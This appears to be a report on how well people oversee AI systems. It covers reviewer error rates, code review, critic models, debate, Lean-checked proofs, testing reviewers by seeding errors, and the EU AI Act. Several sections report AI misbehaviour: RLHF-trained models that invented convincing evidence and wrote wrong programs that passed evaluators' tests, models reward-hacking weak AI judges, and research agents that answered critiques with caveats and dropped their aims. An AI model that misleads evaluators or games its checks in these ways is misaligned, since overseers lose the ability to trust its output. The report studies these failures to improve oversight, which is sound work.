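The specification did best but took longest, partly because people using it went back to the full trace more often to understand what had happened. Each design came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. Participants' explanations are more informative than this comparison. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether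 the agent carried out each one properly.

The researchers then built an interface around the specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a copy of the original trace display. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the paper's averages.

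| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all results | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

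The new interface did not help people catch more errors. It may have helped them find errors faster, but with so few participants the difference in time could be chance. The clearest change was in confidence. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong result were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, so an employer could have used low confidence to pick cases for a second reviewer. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure, so this would not have worked.

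The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A trace can't show a better source that the agent never opened, and one participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

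Catching 13 of 24 errors means the correction rate *c* is at most 54 per cent, because people still have to fix the errors they spot. If they wrongly reject 2 of 24 right results, *c*/*w* is at most 6.5, too low to improve on an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. With no wrong rejections, any correction would help, but the difference between two and none is too small to show that the new interface eliminates them. Everyday performance is probably worse, because these participants knew they were looking for errors and half of the results contained one. People miss more errors when errors are rare. Everyday tasks also often lack a single right answer, which makes them harder to judge.

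### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse the longer people supervise agents. The same person is usually both the user, who wants the task finished, and the overseer, who should be ready to stop it. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than that person can read them, so they use shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also get less practice at the work they have to judge.

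They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems with signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals rewards smooth summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as evidence that someone has checked the work.

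The argument fits what psychologists know about vigilance and lost practice, but it goes further than the evidence on agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts of boredom and fatigue, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis about training. Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users decide what to do with a result, while an agent asks its user to authorise an action in a plan already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that users will fail to adapt.

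The proposed remedies include cognitive forcing, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the interface could also prompt users for reasons, with questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" In the aquarium task, that question might have led a user to notice that the agent had guessed the child's price.

One objection is that more friction produces more automatic clicking. People who already approve without reading can also type "looks fine" without reading, leaving a false record of careful review. Anthropic makes the related argument that a regulation requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains if people use them with fewer interruptions, but its figures on automatic approval support the concern.

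The objection is much stronger against asking for reasons at every step than against asking occasionally. If an agent takes 20 actions an hour and each reason takes 30 seconds to write, the user would spend ten minutes of every hour writing reasons. If only irreversible actions required a reason, the user would write one about every six hours. Mitchell and colleagues want friction at strategic points but also propose limits within which an agent may act without asking, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither side has tested whether people who must state a reason stop more harmful actions. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised *c* but also appeared to raise *w*.

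### More requests than people can review

An organisation with many agents can have too few reviewers even if they all stay alert. If 50 agents each take 20 actions an hour and ask for approval every time, they make 1,000 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, reviewing them all would take at least 34 people working without a break, and reviewing a tenth would take at least four.

What those four people achieve depends on which tenth they see. For the agents' work as a whole,

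*c* = (share of all errors that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer corrects)

If the organisation picks a tenth of requests at random and reviewers correct half of the errors they see, *c* is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent. If the tenth it picks contains 80 per cent of the errors, *c* rises to 40 per cent with the same staff. Better selection therefore raises *c* far more than better reviewers could, because even perfect review of a random tenth would correct only 10 per cent of the errors.

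Sending people only the irreversible actions would reduce their work further. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, people would have to decide on eight requests an hour, which would take 16 minutes. But someone or something has to identify those eight correctly, and a reversible mistake can still do harm before anyone reverses it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having software check whatever needs no judgment, and letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together.

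### Code review at one company

Software teams already review work in batches called pull requests. A programmer or an agent submits a set of changes, and a colleague usually reads it before the team merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

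The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

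These percentages don't show how much the amount of code had grown. The table converts them into approximate amounts, with the early 2025 total set to 100.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests in total than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code, but if each person can examine only a limited number of changes closely, the rest get a quick approval or no human review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

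The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After a developer merged AI-written code, their next pull requests in that part of the codebase were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same errors. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Nobody measured *c* or *w* for the human or the automated reviewers, so we can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

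Human review also became slower where it remained. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merge or rejection, after adjusting for author, month and size. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The company apparently coped by letting more work bypass human review, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

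These results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so others may see smaller gains in output and less strain on review. For companies with similar targets, He and colleagues recommend setting goals for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside goals for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

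## Judging open-ended work that is hard to verify

Market reports, research papers and draft policies are harder to check than AI-written code because a reviewer usually can't run them to see whether they work. Suppose an AI system drafts a proposal for a town council to replace its late buses with minibuses that passengers book by phone, and an official has an afternoon to review it.

Unlike a chess player, the official has no fixed rules, no clear result and no easy way to get a second opinion. The official also has no list of correct proposals to compare the draft with. The scheme may be cheap but unfair to people who can't use a phone, and nobody has settled how much money fairness is worth. Gaube and colleagues count judgments about justice and fairness as part of oversight.

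Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If the draft never mentions that hospital cleaners take the last bus home, every sentence in it can still be true. The effects on passengers may take a year to appear, and other things will have changed by then. To check the passenger forecast properly, the official would have to collect the data and redo the calculation, which is much of the work the AI system was meant to save.

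Experts also often disagree about such work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. If every paper has a right verdict, one committee was wrong each time they disagreed, so on average a committee was wrong on at least one paper in eight. The correction rate *c* and the wrong-override rate *w* are therefore hard to measure for such work.

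### Rated quality and errors caught

These difficulties are compatible with the finding that teams of people and AI do better at creating content than at making decisions, because the two concern different measures. Researchers studying creative work typically score the finished product, for instance by asking judges how good a text is. A person can raise that score by rewriting a dull opening or cutting a repetitive paragraph without noticing that a figure is wrong.

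The official could improve the bus proposal in this way and still overlook the cleaners. Judges rating the proposal would probably overlook them too, since they would read only the proposal. A high rating for a team's writing is therefore weak evidence that the human on the team catches errors.

### When training rewards approval

The gap between approval and correctness can widen if developers train a system to win approval, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

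Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the arguments, with three minutes for each answer and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run it. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

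Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The evaluators also became worse at judging the outputs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
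| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the two-choice questions, the last column gives *c* directly. With the first reward model, *c* fell from 59 to 35 per cent, and with the second, from 53 to 30 per cent. With the first, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were still trying to find errors. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

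Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. They found that the training code had cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length, and estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Under these conditions, the model being trained could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

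They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The short passages alone therefore do not explain the original result.

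Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. The original measurements still show that a model's errors can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, but not how much this happens in commercial training, where developers try to give models the information they need. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading, because models they trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often.

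### Critiques written by another model

A second model can help a reviewer by listing possible faults in an output. William Saunders and colleagues trained models to do this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues developed the idea at OpenAI for computer code. Their model, CriticGPT, quotes part of a program and explains what is wrong with it.

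They also trained CriticGPT on human ratings, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sound good. To prevent this, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the programmers knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it.

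CriticGPT caught more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons.

However, CriticGPT also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. A reviewer who believes in an imaginary bug may "correct" code that works, which raises *w*. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the model write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

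score = predicted rating + *L* × number of passages criticised

A larger value of *L* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would be best for human reviewers.

People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than people working alone. The edited critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims, though still more than those people wrote unaided. For the same coverage, the human-machine teams made fewer false claims than the model did at any setting of *L*. People mainly deleted bad comments and less often added new ones.

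McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating this much for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some raters may also have believed a false critique.

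### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposing answers over several rounds. A judge, who may know less than either model, then picks a winner. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because the opponent can point out the lie and a false claim is harder to defend than to attack.

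*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion when the debaters could. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate gave judges no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no such private information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they do not have.

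*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 human judges. They assessed claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions they questioned two GPT-4o debaters, and in others a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. All the models had reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

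The average for the single adviser hides a large difference. From the paper's figures, judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for the falsehood. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right a share *a* of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

This is higher than debate's 70 per cent when *a* is above about 0.7. An honest adviser that is right nine times out of ten would therefore help more than a debate. Debate is worth considering when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when its developers may have trained it to persuade.

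Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 participants across five experiments, using stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5). They chose scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, and ensured that about half of the participants started with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed had to choose between two statements about American policy on them. After reading a debate, participants were right 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

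The improvement is statistically significant, but the participants began below chance and finished only modestly above it. More confident participants were right more often. Among those who had read a debate or were about to discuss one in a group, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with three in four of the 28 per cent who were at least 85 per cent confident.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged. Voting can help because people make different mistakes. If judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority vote of three judges is right about 65 per cent of the time, and that of seven about 71 per cent.

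In these experiments, a judge chose between two prepared statements. But a policy draft makes dozens of claims and leaves out others, so someone must first decide what is worth debating. For example, if a draft leaves out hospital cleaners and nobody notices, the omission won't be debated.

### Training a model against a critic

Debate can also change the work before a person sees it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge in place of human raters. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also argued against the solution before the judge decided. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the criticism.

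In the ordinary version, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

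The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle fault. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), critics learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers and AI judges, so neither shows how a human reviewer would fare with a policy draft.

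### Whether the helper has the same blind spots

A critic or debater is often the same model as the one it checks, or a closely related one trained on similar data. It may then miss the same errors, and a reviewer who sees no errors flagged may check the work less carefully.

The CriticGPT results cannot rule this out. McAleese and colleagues used bugs that people had inserted and ChatGPT bugs that people had already found. Neither set includes ChatGPT errors that both people and CriticGPT overlook. The researchers also warn that critics may remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent ones of their own.

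Carro and colleagues tested how shared errors affect panels of AI judges by instructing some judges in each panel to start from a false belief and others from a true one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, larger panels were not significantly more accurate. In discussions among three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 18 per cent of the time. The instructions created the shared error, so these figures don't measure how often models share errors in ordinary use.

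One remedy is to mix different models on a panel. In mixed panels of three, the pattern reversed. A judge who was alone in its answer gave it up 19 per cent of the time when it was right and 26 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent. But these judges also had different instructions about their backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Models from different companies can also share errors, since they are trained on much of the same text.

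Another reply is that a model can find faults in work it could not have done better itself. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The reviews did not improve the papers because the agents responded badly to them.

### AI research judged by people who had done it

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and they needed reviewers who could judge the work. They found the researchers behind two unpublished papers and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The agent could not look up the researchers' findings because they were not yet public. The researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

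| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed resembled the original authors'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as real findings, and engaged only shallowly with earlier research. These faults are hard for an outsider to notice because a table of results looks the same whether or not the dataset could have answered the question.

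The two agents requested dozens of rounds of AI review, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing with the same approach. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewer may take a paper's many frank caveats as a sign of care, when the agents should have responded to the criticism with a new experiment.

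The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They reviewed only two papers and rejected both, as would someone who rejected every AI paper, so the study also cannot measure how well they review. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that other experts can judge for themselves, along with as much of the agents' work as they can while one of the original papers remains unpublished. When they gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

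The method also requires reviewers who have already spent months on the question and can give days to the review. An organisation that hands a question to an agent because nobody there has worked on it will not have such a reviewer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, much of the checking can be done without people. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Human referees would need a long time to read them all.

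Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and each step of the argument in Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and what came before. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 for people to check by reading. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but it will make a Lean proof fail unless the error is in the theorem statement itself.

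Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes "by at most 2" and forgets to require that the two primes be different. Pairs such as 11 and 11 then count, so the statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it makes no progress on the conjecture. A reviewer can catch this mistake by reading the few lines of the statement and the definitions they use. This is usually far quicker than reading the whole proof, although the definitions can be long in advanced fields.

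A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or how the model found it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, wants people to treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

News reports differ on whether independent mathematicians have confirmed the results. Engadget says an advisory group confirmed them, but the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI consulted the group only on how to publish them. The group says that people still need to understand and check the arguments, and that someone must take responsibility for what is published. Exame's account is probably more reliable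 because it is more detailed and draws on the group's own recommendations.

Other open-ended work has parts that a computer can check in a similar way. Software can confirm that the costs in the bus proposal add up and that the timetable gives drivers their legal breaks. The official can then spend the afternoon on whether the proposal addresses the right questions. But each check covers only what someone thought to write down, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment found when wrong programs passed all their tests. The official will probably have to talk to people who ride the midnight bus to find out that the cleaners need it.

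## Testing whether the oversight works

Experiments on other people and other systems can suggest a good arrangement, but an organisation still has to find out whether its own reviewers catch errors in their daily work. It can do so in five steps:

1. Name the errors that the reviewer must catch.
2. Give the same cases to the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.
3. Place known errors among real cases, at about the rate at which real errors occur.
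4. Record the correction rate *c*, the wrong-override rate *w*, the time per case and whether each intervention took effect.
5. Repeat the test after some months of use and whenever the model changes.

### Naming the errors

A hospital might list the errors a reviewer should catch, such as missed bleeds, false alarms and reports filed under the wrong patient. For each type of error, it needs to state who decides the right answer, how much harm the error does and how many the reviewer must catch. It should set that number before the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

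Some errors are visible only across many outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses hiring software whose maker promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If the software invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who reads one application at a time cannot see this. A reviewer who sees the totals may still judge the selection fair, since inviting one more woman would close the gap. Before anyone can test for such errors, someone with authority has to choose the standard, and reviewers have to see many applicants' results together.

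The list will also omit errors that nobody has thought of. KataGo's testers had no reason to list its weakness to encirclement until an attacking program found it. So somebody should keep looking for new kinds of failure and add them to the list.

### Comparing the person, the machine and the team

All three have to judge the same cases, because an easier set would inflate the score of whichever one got it. The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with the screen and time they usually have. To avoid showing anyone the same case twice, the organisation can split the cases into two sets. Half of the reviewers judge set A alone and set B with the machine, and the other half do the reverse.

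Confirming a small gain takes a very large test. If a reviewer corrects 50 errors in 1,000 cases and introduces 45, the net gain is five cases, but its standard error is about √(50 + 45), or 9.7, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 14 cases to a gain of 24. Confirming that gain would take about 14,600 cases. The 1,000-case test is still useful because it shows that a loss of more than about 14 cases in 1,000 is unlikely.

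### False threats in airport baggage

In ordinary work, *w* is easier to measure than *c*. Reviewers of an accurate machine change few outputs, so a second person can recheck every change. To measure *c*, someone would have to search for errors among all the outputs the reviewer left unchanged.

Airport security has the same problem. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that officers decide within seconds whether an X-ray image shows a prohibited item. If an officer flags a bag, colleagues typically search it by hand and test it for traces of explosive, which shows whether the flag was right. If the officer passes the bag, it goes onto the aircraft, and nobody may ever find out whether the officer missed something.

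Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some real bags. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). It is meant to help officers detect real threats, which are rare, and it also identifies officers who miss too many.

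An organisation can test its reviewers in the same way by seeding errors among an AI system's outputs. It has to take more care than an airport, because an altered medical report could reach a patient, whereas a projected gun exists only on the screen. The software must hold each seeded case until the reviewer has decided, then restore the original output for proper review.

Seeded errors give a misleading result if they are too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because of image flaws or an implausible scene, and that this could make the method less effective. Suppose 20 of 50 seeded errors have a telltale flaw, and a reviewer catches all 20 and 18 of the other 30. The test gives a *c* of 76 per cent, although the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of realistic errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a sample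 of projected images for such flaws, and an organisation could ask experienced reviewers to do the same with its seeded errors.

Reusing the system's own past errors avoids most artificial flaws, but somebody has already noticed those errors. Errors nobody has noticed are probably harder to catch, so even a realistic test is likely to overstate *c*.

Seeding too often also inflates the measured detection rate, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common (the low-prevalence effect describes the reverse, that they miss more when errors are rare). If an organisation puts 50 seeded errors into 500 cases from a machine with a 1 per cent error rate, about one case in nine will be wrong, and reviewers will be far more alert than usual. Seeding one case in a hundred only raises the error rate to about 2 per cent, but a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will then take 25 working days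 to see 50 seeded errors.

Even at this rate, seeding may keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be, which is a reason to make it a permanent part of the job. If an organisation stops seeding once its reviewers have passed, *c* may fall.

### What 50 seeded errors can prove

A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 seeded errors has a measured *c* of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 96 per cent. The interval narrows slowly as the number of seeded errors grows. The table shows how many ordinary cases a reviewer would have to read, on average, to see the same number of natural errors if the machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

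| Errors in the test | Caught | 95% interval for *c* | Ordinary cases needed | Reading time at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 5,000 | 167 hours |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 10,000 | 333 hours |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 20,000 | 667 hours |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 50,000 | 1,667 hours |

Without seeding, someone would also have to work out the right answer in each of those ordinary cases to see which errors the reviewer missed.

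A reviewer who catches all 50 seeded errors could still have a miss rate of several per cent. If the true miss rate were 6 per cent, the reviewer would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.94⁵⁰) of catching all 50. As a rule of thumb, after *n* seeded errors and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent of a very dangerous kind of error, an organisation would need to test them on about 300 examples of it and find no misses.

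Seeding errors does not help to measure *w*, the rate at which reviewers wrongly change right outputs. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, *c*/*w* must exceed 99 for review to improve the results. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 seeded errors and wrongly changes 5 of 1,000 right outputs has a ratio of 180. Because five is such a small count, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 75 to 430, so this reviewer could be making the results worse. At the same rates, the test would need about 2,200 right outputs to put the whole interval above 99.

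Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain. If each reviewer is tested on ten seeded errors, one who catches 70 per cent in the long run has a 15 per cent chance of catching at least nine, and one who catches 90 per cent has a 7 per cent chance of catching seven or fewer. An employer should collect far more than ten results for a reviewer before retraining or removing them.

### Following the intervention through

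At Kenwood High School, the district's staff cancelled the false alert within two minutes, but the police still came. A test that stopped at the reviewer's decision would have counted this as a success. A useful drill checks that the last person who could act on the alert has seen the cancellation. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors but only 80 per cent of their corrections take effect, the relevant value of *c* is 72 per cent.

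For an AI agent, the test should count the actions it takes after someone tries to stop it. If the stop command takes ten minutes to work, an agent that performs 20 actions an hour will perform about three more, and one of them may be irreversible.

The time per case shows how much of the reviewers' time the oversight takes, and a sudden drop in it can be a warning. If reviewers used to spend two minutes on a case and now spend 15 seconds on similar ones, they have either become very skilled or stopped checking properly. Whether they still catch the seeded errors helps to show which.

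### When to test again

A good test result can become outdated even if the software stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs, and the colonoscopy study gives this some support. Spatola wants public agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. New staff should also be tested, since the scores of the people they replace may not apply to them.

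Fifty seeded errors are too few to detect a moderate decline. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 in January and 40 of 50 in July, their catch rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. Each round needs about 200 seeded errors to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 90 to 80 per cent. An organisation that seeds errors continuously can collect that many without holding a special test.

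A new model needs a new test because it will make different errors, which the old seeded errors may not resemble. A more accurate model also requires a higher *c*/*w*. Langer and colleagues leave open whether every software update or change of staff should trigger another test. A sensible compromise is to run a full test for a new model and a short round of seeded errors after a minor update.

### What European law requires

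Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in education, hiring, credit scoring and public services, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

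- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for failures
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

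Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty matters because deployers control much of what causes automation bias, such as workload, although Article 14 mentions the bias only in the provider's duties.

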